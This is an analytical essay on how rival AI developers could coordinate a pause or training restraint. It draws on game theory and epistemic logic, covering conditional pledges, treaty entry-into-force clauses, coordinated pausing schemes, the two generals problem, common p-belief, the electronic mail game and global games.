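Developers may be more willing to offer restraint if it depends on their competitors doing the same. Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They interpret this as a proposal that each firm limit its output until the other cheats, then return to full production. If both firms care enough about later profits, neither gains by cheating, so the proposal is self-committing. It is usually not self-signaling, because even a firm that plans to cheat profits when its competitor holds back.

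With three developers, conditional pledges can fail even if everyone is sincere. Let $r_A$ stand for "A restrains itself", and likewise for B and C. The three pledges are then:

$$(r_B \wedge r_C) \rightarrow r_A, \qquad (r_A \wedge r_C) \rightarrow r_B, \qquad (r_A \wedge r_B) \rightarrow r_C$$

If all three race, none of the conditions holds, so nobody has broken a pledge. Of the eight possible combinations of restraint and racing, the pledges exclude only the three in which exactly two developers restrain themselves. They therefore permit universal racing as well as universal restraint. Making the pledges common knowledge does not help. B's duty begins when A and C restrain themselves, but A and C are each waiting in the same way, and all three can know this and still carry on training.

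Gilbert also denies that conditional commitments combine to form a joint one. If A says "I will if you will" and B replies "Then I will," Gilbert holds that each has made only a personal commitment, which it can cancel alone. In a joint commitment, the parties express readiness to be bound together, and all become bound at the same moment.

Treaties achieve something similar with an entry-into-force clause, which makes the parties' duties depend on signatures or ratifications rather than on anyone's conduct. Suppose the text of 1 March had said that the limit would apply from 1 April, provided that the boards of A, B and C had all ratified it by 15 March. A's board can ratify first without risk, because if C's board refuses, the limit never applies and A can keep racing for a payoff of 2 instead of restraining itself alone for 0. If all three ratify, the inspectorate can announce this on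 a call with everyone present, and the limit binds them all from the same day, so nobody has to stop first. The threshold breaks the circle because the boards can ratify before any developer has restrained itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clause of this kind. It was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th state deposited its ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature in January 1993. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, so the convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Because any 65 states were enough, it took effect without Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile and did not ratify until November 1997. For three developers who each get 0 if a rival advances, the clause should name all three, although this gives each a veto.

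An entry-into-force clause can make it common knowledge that the limit applies from 1 April. But it does not change the payoffs, so in a prisoner's dilemma all three developers might ratify and then start their training runs on 2 April.

### A pause that begins with a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), an early proposal for AI developers, ties their duties to test results. Developers would evaluate their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models. The other developers would be notified and pause work on their own similar models. All of them would stop publishing related research. They would investigate, add safety measures and resume only once they reached agreed safety thresholds.

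This pledge is also conditional, but B must pause once a model's failure is announced, whether or not C pauses, so the developers don't end up waiting for one another. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who announces the failure and who checks that the other developers respond.

| Version | Who announces the failure | Who checks the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public |
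| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor they all use | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

In the first two versions, a developer has to report its own failure, which halts its own work. If A says nothing, B and C cannot tell whether its model passed or A is hiding a failure. An auditor that runs the tests itself does not have to rely on A's honesty, and Alaga and Schuett find that version particularly promising as a compromise between what is desirable and what developers might accept.

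The auditor would still have to notify all the developers together, since separate messages would leave the same doubt as A's emailed signature. The recipients also need to agree on what the notice requires. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail and which other models count as similar, so B might stop a run that C would consider exempt. The notice establishes only that a model failed its test, so somebody still has to check whether B and C have paused. Even under a pausing agreement, a developer could choose to carry on and pay the contractual penalty.

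### Could a few leaders simply agree?

The problem may be easier than this machinery makes it look. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, yet appear to be giving in to an arms race. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four discussed it and decided they wanted one. She accepts that China's leader would have to take part, but asks what exactly prevents the four from approaching him.

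Grace is right that small numbers help. Four people can meet in one room, and what they say there can immediately become common knowledge among them. If they fear a catastrophe as much as they say, they may well have the payoffs of an assurance game, and Charness's results suggest that a conversation could then do a lot to help them cooperate.

But their public warnings are cheap talk too, because a leader who meant to keep racing would also want the other three to stop. Grace addresses this only by asking whether the four could not "figure out the verification and policing details". In a prisoner's dilemma, those details determine whether anyone has a reason to comply. Alaga and Schuett also note concerns that a collective pausing agreement would violate antitrust law in the United States and the European Union.

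Grace is probably right that the leaders could reach an agreement faster than most people assume. But a month later, none of them could tell from having been at the meeting whether the other three companies were still holding back.

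## What uncertain delay does to common knowledge

After the signing or the meeting, the parties learn about one another only through messages, which can be lost or delayed. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because computers on a network also have to coordinate using only messages.

### Two generals and a messenger

The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army, North and South, are camped on hills above a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no prior plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. In the version told in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses,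 1990), nothing goes wrong on the night the generals try to coordinate.

North sends the message "Let's attack at dawn," and it arrives. North doesn't know that it arrived, so South sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But South doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived, and it knows that North will not attack without it. North therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge but leaves the sender of the last message unsure whether it arrived.

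No number of deliveries is enough, and the proof is by induction. Suppose that under some plan the generals always attack together or not at all. The plan cannot work with no deliveries, because South would never have heard of the attack. Now assume that no plan works with $k$ deliveries, but that one works with $k+1$. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work with $k$ deliveries, which contradicts the assumption.

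Halpern and Moses also prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They trace the impossibility to a more general theorem that if any message may be lost, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. (If both generals have accurate clocks, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but this happens without messages.) Even if the generals need not attack at the same moment, no plan can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. A plan can, however, make a joint attack very likely.

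Developers A and B would face the generals' problem if they wanted to halt their training runs on the same morning, had to arrange it through messages that might not arrive, and each insisted on being certain that the other would halt.

### A report that takes no time or 14 days

The same theorem holds even if every message is certain to arrive but may take any length of time. A firm upper limit on the delay may not be enough for common knowledge either. Halpern and Moses show this with two processors, R2 and D2. A message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and R2 can't tell which.

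Suppose ε is 14 days. On 1 June the inspectorate finds that A complied through 30 April. Its report contains commercial secrets, so instead of publishing it, the inspectorate sends it to B through a government office. The office either forwards it the same day or holds it for exactly 14 days. The inspectorate doesn't hear which, and the report doesn't include the date it was sent. These facts about the channel are common knowledge.

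Let $s$ stand for "the inspectorate has sent the report", and write $K_I$ for what the inspectorate knows. The knowledge builds up as follows:

- By 15 June the report must have arrived, so the inspectorate knows that B knows of it. Hence $K_I K_B\,s$ holds from 15 June and not before.
- B does not know the sending date. On the day it receives the report, it has to allow for the possibility that the inspectorate sent it that same day and will need 14 days to be sure of its arrival. B therefore has to wait 14 days after receipt before it knows that $K_I K_B\,s$ holds.
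- The inspectorate has to allow for the possibility that B received the report only on 15 June. It cannot be sure until 29 June that B's wait is over, so $K_I K_B K_I K_B\,s$ holds from 29 June.

Each further round of "the inspectorate knows that B knows" takes another 14 days:

$$(K_I K_B)^n\,s \quad \text{holds from } 14n \text{ days after 1 June, and no earlier.}$$

By 31 May of the following year, 26 rounds have passed. Common knowledge requires infinitely many, so the parties never reach it, even though B may have had the report since the first day.

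The path test for common knowledge gives the same result. On 1 June the inspectorate can't rule out that B will receive the report on 15 June. If B receives it then, B can't rule out that the inspectorate sent it that day. An inspectorate that sent it on 15 June can't rule out that it will arrive on 29 June. Each pair of moves shifts the possible sending date 14 days later. Whatever today's date is, the path eventually reaches a state in which the inspectorate has not yet sent anything and B has no finding about A.

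An undated acknowledgement from B may not show when B received the message. If B replies at once by the same route and the reply arrives on 15 June, the inspectorate knows that one of the two journeys took 14 days but not which one. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) proves a general version of this for two parties whose clocks may also disagree. Even if the two parties write back and forth forever, nothing new becomes common knowledge between them as long as the round trip does not reveal how long each leg took.

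The proof works whether the uncertainty is 14 days or a millisecond. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, people cannot gain common knowledge of any new fact, because even children listening to their father don't all take in his words at exactly the same instant. This applies to the ceremony of 1 March too, since B may have registered A's signature slightly before C did.

According to Halpern and Moses, people can safely act as if they had learned something simultaneously if nothing they ever observe will contradict that assumption. The ceremony meets this condition, because B and C will never find out who saw the signature first, and nothing they do depends on it. A gap of 14 days is harder to ignore. If the inspectorate treats the finding as common knowledge from 1 June, it may be wrong for two weeks, and in that time B could start a run because it has heard nothing about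 A. Halpern and Moses describe a similar "window of vulnerability" in databases that store copies of the same records at several sites, when some sites have entered a transaction and others have not.

### Dated reports

A simple remedy is to date the report. Suppose it states that the inspectorate sent it on 1 June, everyone uses the same calendar, and 14 days is still the longest possible delay. Whenever B receives the report, it can now work out that the inspectorate will be sure of its arrival by 15 June. The report can have arrived only on 1 June or on 15 June. B has it by 15 June in either case, so the finding is common knowledge from that day, even if the inspectorate never learns when the report arrived.

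The parties must also have common knowledge of these arrangements, so the agreement should spell them out. If B even suspects that the inspectorate doesn't trust the 14-day limit, the doubts return. If the government office may lose a report, the date does not help, because B and the inspectorate are in the same position as the generals.

A fixed delay would work as well as a date. If the office always held reports for exactly 14 days, an undated report would become common knowledge on the 14th day. A channel that is always slow is therefore better for creating common knowledge than one that is usually fast. The inspectorate could use this by sending A, B and C sealed copies that all three open at noon on 15 June.

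A publication schedule does more. If the agreement says that the report on April goes out on 1 June, B can infer the sending date even if the inspectorate forgets to write it down. If B has received nothing by the end of 15 June, it also knows that the inspectorate missed its date. Without a schedule, B could not tell a suppressed report from one that the inspectorate was still writing.

On 15 June, then, the parties have common knowledge that A complied through 30 April, 46 days earlier. This fact still holds after the wait because it is what Halpern and Moses call *stable*, meaning that once true, it remains true. A's present compliance isn't stable, so even a carefully dated report of it could be false by the time B opened it.

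Regular reports extend the period for which compliance is common knowledge, but that period always ends some time before the present. Suppose the report covering May goes out on 1 July and becomes common knowledge on 15 July. On 14 July, the latest compliance that is common knowledge is still that of 30 April, 75 days earlier. The next day the gap falls to 45 days, then grows again. More frequent reports and a shorter maximum delay would shorten the gap, but the inspectors' work also takes time.

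### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Parties that don't have to act on the same day can make do with less. Halpern and Moses define three weaker states by changing what "everyone knows" means:

- $E^{\diamond} p$: each party knows p at some time, past, present or future.
- $E^{\varepsilon} p$: each party knows p at some time within an interval of length ε that includes the present.
- $E^{T} p$: each party knows p when its own clock reads T.

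Common knowledge of p is the weakest X that satisfies $X = E(p \wedge X)$. Replacing E with the new operators gives *eventual*, *epsilon-* and *timestamped* common knowledge. Each corresponds to a kind of joint action, and which of them the parties can attain depends on the channel. Fagin and colleagues give the same conditions for attacks that only have to happen eventually or within a set interval.

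| Delivery of the report | What the parties can attain | What they can be sure of doing |
|---|---|---|
| It may get lost | None of these states through messages | Nothing that requires both to act |
| It is certain to arrive, with no time limit | Eventual common knowledge | Acting sooner or later |
| It takes up to 14 days and has no date | Epsilon-common knowledge, with ε = 14 days | Acting within 14 days of each other |
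| It takes up to 14 days and has a date, but clocks differ | Timestamped common knowledge | Acting at a set time on their own clocks |
| It takes up to 14 days and has a date, and clocks agree | Full common knowledge on day 14 | Acting at the same moment |

Timestamped common knowledge is probably the closest to what an international agreement would produce. Suppose A is in San Francisco and B is in Beijing, each must pause at midnight on 15 June by its own clock, and a dated report is certain to have reached both by then. They have timestamped common knowledge, and B will pause 15 hours before A because of the time difference. An agreement could also stagger the steps, so that B stops exactly a week after A. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) describes work by Ben-Zvi and Moses that generalises common knowledge to parties who act at such prearranged intervals.

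Epsilon-common knowledge suits only stable facts. $E^{\varepsilon} p$ requires p to be true only at some moments in the interval, so everyone may come to know both p and not-p within the same fortnight. If p is "A is complying", A could comply in the first week and violate the limit in the second, making p true and then false. A stable fact, such as A's compliance through 30 April, cannot change in this way, so $E^{\varepsilon} p$ means that everyone will know p within ε.

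Gonczarowski and Moses prefer to change the definition of common knowledge. They ask what each party knows when a particular event happens to it, rather than what everyone knows at one moment. In the 14-day example, the inspectorate knows when it sends the report that B will know, on receiving it, that the inspectorate knew its contents when sending it, and so on without end. They prove that a message's content becomes common knowledge in this sense if and only if the sending and the receipt *co-occur*, meaning that either both happen at some time or neither does. An undated report that is certain to arrive meets this condition, but a report that may get lost does not.

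They justify the change by showing what the parties can do with such knowledge. In their example, two generals have to attack at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Neither has a clock that works between noon and sundown. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. Common knowledge in the old sense doesn't arise until sundown, which is too late to prepare. But the first general can start preparing when he sends the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives, and neither would gain by doing otherwise. In the same way, if the agreement only requires B and the inspectorate each to complete some step by 1 July, an undated report sent on 1 June may be enough, but the report needs a date if they have to act on the same day.

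The new definition allows the parties to know something at different times, but it must still be true when each party knows it. Gonczarowski and Moses give an extreme example from *Back to the Future Part II*, in which a man posts a letter in 1885 for delivery to his friend in 1955. On their definition, the letter's content is common knowledge between the sender when he sends it and the friend when he receives it, even though the sender died decades before it arrived. The friend can be certain that the sender was alive in 1885, but not that he is still alive in 1955.

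### When a party stops responding

In all these examples messages could be late or lost, but the parties themselves kept working. Dwork and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, studied groups in which some members may crash. (A crashed member stops sending messages, possibly after only some of the recipients have received theirs.)

Suppose that the inspectorate, A, B and C exchange messages in daily rounds, that every message sent arrives the same day, and that at most one of the four may crash. In the first round, the inspectorate starts sending out a finding but crashes after sending only B's copy. B doesn't know that A and C lack the finding. In the second round, everyone forwards what they have. The one possible crash has already happened, so B's copies reach A and C. If the inspectorate had not crashed, all three would have had the finding after the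 first round. Either way, every party still running has the finding by the end of the second round, and all of them can work this out in advance. If up to $f$ parties may crash, $f+1$ rounds are enough, because at least one round must pass without a crash.

Early crashes can shorten the wait. With two possible crashes, the parties may need three rounds to agree, but if both happen openly in the first round, no more crashes are possible and the survivors can agree in the second. According to Moses and Tuttle, Dwork and Moses worked out what the parties must know to agree simultaneously under such conditions, and derived a protocol from it. A developer that forwards a forged finding would cause more trouble than one that stops sending messages.

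### Learning separately

B and C might also each watch A through their own sources and never share what they find. *Common Learning* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2008) shows that this can often still lead to something like common knowledge. In its model, two observers each receive a series of private signals about a fixed unknown value, and the signals in one period are independent of those in any other. If each observer's signals can take only finitely many forms and are enough for it to learn the value, the value becomes *approximate* common knowledge: each observer is nearly certain of it, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain, and so on.

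The proof depends on how B's evidence bears on C's. If B's signals roughly match what a given value would produce, B expects C's signals to match it even more closely, so the doubts do not grow from one level to the next. Cripps and colleagues give an example with infinitely many possible signals in which this property fails and common learning fails with it.

Their result applies to questions with a fixed answer, such as whether A kept to the limit in April, though evidence about that may keep arriving for months. It does not cover whether A is keeping to the limit now, because that answer can change.

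Adding communication can leave two parties further from common knowledge than silence would. In an example from *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2010), party A knows a fact from the start and party B discovers it at a random date. Here, the fact could be whether A kept to the limit in April. If they never communicate, A becomes more and more certain as the months pass that B has found out, and the fact becomes approximate common knowledge. Now suppose B sends A a short undated notice as soon as it finds out, and the notice takes one or two weeks to arrive, with equal probability. Steiner and Stewart prove that approximate common knowledge then never gets beyond a certain level of confidence short of certainty, however long the two wait.

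Until the notice arrives, A takes the silence as a sign that B may not know yet. Once it arrives, A thinks the notice may have taken only one week, while B thinks it may have taken two. Alternating between these two doubts gives later and later dates for B's discovery, as with the 14-day report, until the date is in the future. The harm comes from A's expectation of a notice, so it occurs even while B has nothing to send.

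A fast channel makes this problem worse, because silence on a fast channel is stronger evidence that nobody has sent anything. Suppose that each week B has a chance λ of finding out, if it has not already, and a notice on its way has a chance δ of arriving. If δ is greater than λ, A's probability that B has found out approaches λ/δ after a long silence. With λ at 10% and δ at 50%, that is only 20%. If δ is no greater than λ, A attributes the silence to the slow channel, the probability approaches 100%, and common learning still occurs. Dating each message also preserves common learning, as long as the exchange is practically certain to end at some point. Developers who send each other informal assurances between the inspectorate's reports should therefore date those assurances.

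### Lederman's objection

The generals' predicament depends on the claim that rational generals will attack only if they have common knowledge, or at least common belief, that both will. Harvey Lederman, whose sailboat example cast doubt on common knowledge gained by perception, also questions this claim. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, sees the coordinated attack problem as a conflict between three claims:

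1. Rational generals attack only if they commonly believe that they will.
2. Messages that may get lost cannot give them this common belief.
3. It can be rational to attack after a few messages.

On the standard reading, the mathematics supports the first two claims, so the third must be rejected. Lederman finds this hard to accept. He imagines the generals telling their queen that they could not attack because they had exchanged only seventeen messages. In experiments on close variants of the problem, many people take the risk after a few messages, and much everyday coordination has the same structure. If all of this is irrational under the theory, then the theory is a poor guide to what people will sensibly do.

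He also considers the suggestion that the generals have common belief after five or six messages. That may be true of people who don't think about it closely. But a general could notice exactly which level of knowledge is missing and still reason that anyone who has received three messages will attack, so he should attack too.

Lederman therefore rejects the first claim. The proof of that claim assumes that the generals commonly believe each other to be rational, where a rational general attacks only if he believes the other will. Lederman shows that, for any finite number of levels $n$, both generals can be rational, believe this of each other up to level $n$, and attack without common belief that they will. His models consist of a chain of possibilities, and near its far end North attacks without believing that South will. Neither general has to take that possibility seriously himself.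 It matters only for their beliefs about each other's beliefs, many levels up.

An obvious reply is to stipulate that the generals commonly believe each other to be rational, which brings back the impossibility. Lederman accepts this but denies that it creates a paradox. He says it seems rational for people to attack after a few messages, and concludes that people lack common belief in one another's rationality. Richmond Thomason places Lederman's arguments alongside Sperber and Wilson's older objection that people who assume mutual knowledge may always be mistaken. He regards that objection as a form of scepticism that needs a philosophical rather than a technical answer.

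Another reply is that Halpern and Moses proved a different result, that no plan can *guarantee* that neither general ever attacks alone. Lederman's models do not provide such a plan, since they include a possibility in which North attacks alone. Halpern and Moses themselves say that real generals can probably do without the guarantee, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gonczarowski and Moses would add that a definition which drops simultaneity helps only when messages are certain to arrive. They hold that when messages may be lost, common knowledge is missing in practice as well as formally. Messages may be lost in Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, which Lederman treats as a second paradox of the same kind.

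How much uncertain delay hinders the developers depends largely on whether they need a guarantee. With the original payoffs of the assurance game, A should restrain itself once it is more than two-thirds sure that both rivals will, and a few confirmations might make it that sure. If A instead refused to pause without certainty that B would pause on the same day, it could still be training after exchanging seventeen messages with B.

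## How close to common knowledge is close enough

In the assurance game, A does not need to be certain about B and C to cooperate. But B and C's choices depend on how sure they are of A, so their doubts about A's doubts matter too. Game theorists have found that some states that look very close to common knowledge are useless for cooperation, while others that look cruder work nearly as well as common knowledge itself.

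### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) turned the coordinated attack problem into a game between self-interested players. In our version, the players are two AI developers, A and B, and only A learns whether a new method of counting chips from a distance works. Both do best to pause together if it works and to carry on if it fails.

| A developer's choice | The other's choice | Payoff if the method works | Payoff if it fails |
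|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 1 | 0 |
| Pause | Carry on | −2 | −2 |
| Carry on | Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on | Carry on | 0 | 1 |

Rubinstein's argument holds as long as the loss from pausing alone is larger than the gain from pausing together. When the method works, each payoff is 2 lower than in the assurance game, so a developer should pause if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

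Suppose the method has a 49% chance of working, the probability used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If it works, A's computer emails B's, and the two computers keep replying to each other automatically until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each developer sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

- *A has sent none.* The method has failed, so A carries on.
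- *B has sent none.* Either the method has failed (51%) or it works and A's first email got lost (0.49%). Failure is about 99% likely, and then A carries on. So B carries on.
- *A has sent one.* A knows that the method works but has no reply. Either its email got lost, or the email arrived and B's reply got lost. The probability that A's own email got lost is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01} = \frac{1}{2 - 0.01} \approx 50.3\%$$

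In that case B has sent nothing and carries on, so A is at most 49.7% sure that B will pause, and carries on too. If B has sent one message, B knows that the method works and that A knows it. But there is a 50.3% chance that B's reply got lost, which would leave A in the position just described, so B carries on.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. On average the computers send 100 messages before one gets lost. By then both developers know that the method works, know that the other knows, and so on for about 100 levels, yet neither pauses. A better channel doesn't help, because the probability in the formula never falls below one half. Strictly, this is the only equilibrium in which A carries on when the method fails. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more than two players who hold public meetings but never all meet at once.

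### Why one message can beat a hundred

Now suppose that A sends a single email if the method works, and B's computer doesn't reply. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) shows that cooperation is then easy. A pauses if it sent the email, and B pauses if it received it. A is 99% sure that the email arrived, which is well above two thirds, and B knows that A sent it. When the method works, they pause together 99% of the time.

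The automatic replies did harm because A came to expect them. Without a reply to wait for, silence is no reason for alarm.

Even the long exchange would be harmless if both developers could commit in advance to the best joint plan, in which A pauses whenever the method works and B pauses on receiving the first email. Without that commitment, A no longer wants to pause once it has sent its email and heard nothing back. Another remedy is a mediator who tells both developers at once that the method works, instead of leaving one to inform the other. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that this can also make cooperation possible if messages fail rarely enough.

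The single email and the long exchange differ in what the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet called *common p-belief*. Its definition is that of common knowledge, with "knows" replaced at every level by "believes with probability at least p". If p is 90%, everyone is at least 90% sure of the fact, everyone is at least 90% sure that everyone is that sure, and so on. As with common knowledge, we can check for common p-belief without going through the levels one by one. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. Monderer and Samet proved that when a p-evident event happens, everything it implies is common p-belief.

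Whenever A's email is sent and arrives, A gives this a probability of 99% and B is certain of it, so it is common 0.99-belief that the method works. Morris and Shin show that in the long exchange, it is never common p-belief that the method works, for any p of one half or more.

The main result of Monderer and Samet's *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, in the form given by Oyama (2015), applies to games with finitely many players and actions. For any equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing its action, there is some p below 1 such that each player's action remains best as long as the player is at least p sure that all the others will stick to theirs. If the payoffs are common p-belief, the players can behave just as they would under common knowledge. For joint restraint in the assurance game, p is two thirds.

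High confidence at each level of a chain of beliefs isn't quite the same as common p-belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives an example with six equally likely states, in which a fact holds in states 1, 2 and 3. A cannot tell state 1 from 2, or 5 from 6, but can identify 3 and 4. B can tell only whether the state is one of 1, 3 and 4 or one of 2, 5 and 6. When the true state is 3, every statement of the form "A believes that B believes that A believes the fact", however long, holds with at least 60% confidence. Yet the fact is not common 0.6-belief. States 1 and 3 are the only ones where both parties believe the fact with that confidence, and state 3 is the only one where both believe that they both believe it. B gives state 3 a probability of only one third, so the next level fails. An inspectorate that interviewed each party about the other's beliefs could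 therefore get reassuring answers at every level and still be wrong about whether the parties will cooperate.

### How old may a clean report be?

Parties can have common p-belief about something they cannot know, such as whether everyone is complying today. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature.

Suppose that the latest public report is clean for A, B and C and describes the situation D months ago. Since then, each developer has been liable to start violating the limit at a rate of 2% a month, independently of the others, because of a change of leadership, a secret government order or a mistake. (Deliberate violation for gain is a separate problem.) The chance that one developer is still complying is $e^{-0.02D}$. The chance that both of A's rivals are still complying is therefore

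$$q(D) = e^{-0.02D} \times e^{-0.02D} = e^{-0.04D}$$

This equals two thirds when D is $\ln(1.5)/0.04$, or about 10.1 months.

To show that the confidence is common, let F be the event "the report is clean and all three developers are complying". When F happens, A has read the report and knows that it is complying. A's only doubt is about B and C, so it gives F a probability of $e^{-0.04D}$. B and C give F the same probability. F is therefore p-evident with $p = e^{-0.04D}$, and since F implies that everyone is complying, it is common p-belief that everyone is complying. So for ten months after the date the report describes, each developer has reason to restrain itself if it expects the others to do so unless they have lapsed. If C has secretly lapsed, F is false, but A and B can't tell and go on restraining themselves.

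The period is shorter when there are more parties, because each has more rivals to worry about. A higher threshold, such as the 80% that applies if an advancing developer takes some of its rivals' customers, also shortens it.

| Number of parties | Months a clean report lasts if restraint needs 2/3 | Months it lasts if restraint needs 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
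| 12 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

With the monthly reports described earlier, the developers' common knowledge of compliance was between 45 and 75 days out of date. At 75 days, each developer in a group of three would still be 90% confident that all the others were complying. In a group of six, that confidence would be 78%. In a group of twelve it would be 58%, which is too low.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If inspectors wrongly clear each developer 5% of the time, three developers can rely on the report for only 7.6 months. The parties also need to agree on the monthly rate. If B suspects that C estimates it at 4%, B has to expect C to give up after five months. And a state that can't tell whether its own companies are complying will be less confident than the formula assumes.

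The period runs out when the report is 10.1 months old, and on that day A, B and C all lose their reason to restrain themselves. Everyone can see that the period has ended, so each knows that the others have lost their reason too. There is a 54% chance that all three are still complying on that day, so the agreement would more often than not collapse before anyone had violated it.

### Where high confidence fails

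The report in this illustration has a date. If messages are undated, self-interested parties may never act, even if their payoffs depend only on what everyone is doing at the moment. Suppose A sends B a message that the two should pause, and it arrives either at once or after 14 days, with equal probability. If both followed instructions, A could pause when it sends the message and B when it receives it, so A would pause alone for at most 14 days.

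But suppose each wants to pause only while it is more than two-thirds sure that the other is pausing. If B plans to pause y days after receipt, then y days after sending, A thinks there is only an even chance that B has begun, so A waits until day y + 14. If A plans to pause x days after sending, B can't be sure that A has begun until x days after receipt, so B waits for x days. Their plans fit together only if x = y + 14 and y = x, which is impossible. Morris and Shin conclude that in the only equilibrium neither ever acts.

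They also find that common p-belief is not enough if the parties choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose A and B want to match each other's pace of development, and to go slower when a risk gauge reads "high" than when it reads "low". A sees the gauge, and B sees a copy that is wrong 1% of the time. If each party's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between their paces, A's best pace when the gauge reads "low" is 99% of B's "low" pace plus 1% of B's "high" pace. The difference between A's two paces is therefore 98% of the difference between B's. By the same reasoning, B's difference has to be 98% of A's. Both can be true only if both differences are zero, so each party keeps to one pace whatever the gauge reads. This is a reason to write a few fixed limits into an agreement instead of a sliding scale.

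### When each party has its own evidence

A public report gives everyone the same evidence, but developers also form private judgements, which are bound to differ a little. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that tiny differences can decide the outcome. They studied *global games*, in which each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea with two players who each choose whether to invest in a project. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not. A player who stays out gets 0. If both know that θ is 0.3, both investing is an equilibrium, and so is both staying out. Now suppose each player sees only an estimate of θ.

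- A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out.
- A player whose estimate is just above 0 thinks that the other's is about as likely to be lower as higher. It therefore expects the other to stay out about half the time, and stays out too.
- This affects players with slightly higher estimates in the same way, and the argument climbs to 0.5, where an even chance of company is just enough.

A similar argument starts with players whose estimates are above 1, who invest whatever the other player does, and works down to 0.5. So if the true value is 0.3 and the errors are small, both players will almost certainly stay out, although each would gain if both invested.

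Three developers who all have to restrain themselves are worse off. Suppose the value of joint restraint, v, which was 3 in the assurance game, depends on how dangerous a race would be, and each developer has its own estimate. Advancing is worth 2, and restraint is worth 0 unless everyone restrains itself. Consider a developer whose estimate leaves it indifferent between advancing and restraint, and suppose the others would restrain themselves only if their estimates were higher than its own. As Morris and Shin explain, a developer with only its own estimate to go on can't tell whether that estimate is high or low compared with the others'. It therefore assigns a probability of 1/3 to having the lowest estimate, which is the only case in which both rivals restrain themselves. With N parties, the probability is 1/N.

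Restraint is then worth v/3, which is more than 2 only if v is above 6. With six parties, v would have to be above 12. At 3, the developers race, even if their estimates differ only in the third decimal place. (A value of 6 is enough only in the most cooperative equilibrium. Universal racing is an equilibrium at any v, because restraint is worth nothing to a developer on its own.)

Now suppose an independent panel publishes an estimate of 3, and all three developers trust it far more than their own estimates. A developer whose own estimate was 2.5 can tell that it is probably more pessimistic than its rivals, because they have read the panel's figure too. It can expect them to restrain themselves, and joint restraint becomes an equilibrium again. Whether this happens depends on how precise the public evidence is compared with the private evidence, as *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*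 (Morris and Shin, 2007) notes in reviewing criticisms of the theory.

Public evidence can also lead the parties to coordinate on the worse outcome. If the panel publishes an estimate of 1.9, everyone advances. An event that contains little information about compliance may have the same effect. Suppose the inspectorate misses its publication date. Even developers with good private evidence that the others are complying have a reason to race if they expect the others to treat the missed date as the start of a race. Morris and Shin use this reasoning to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. Traders learn little about the economy from such a statement, but they learn that other traders have heard it too.

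### Racing when the danger is uncertain

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence. The first to develop it receives W, and the other receives S. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

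Accelerating improves a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, whatever the other does. This is worth

$$g = (0.5 - x)(W - S)$$

Accelerating also brings on the cost c if the other country stays on the baseline, but if the other is already accelerating, both will bear c anyway. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c and in an assurance game if g is smaller. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in either case.

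Suppose W is 100, S is 20 and x is 0.25, so g is 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. If c is 30, both can stay on the baseline, but only if each is confident enough that the other will. A country that thinks the other will stay with probability q should stay too if qc is greater than g, which here means q must be above two thirds.

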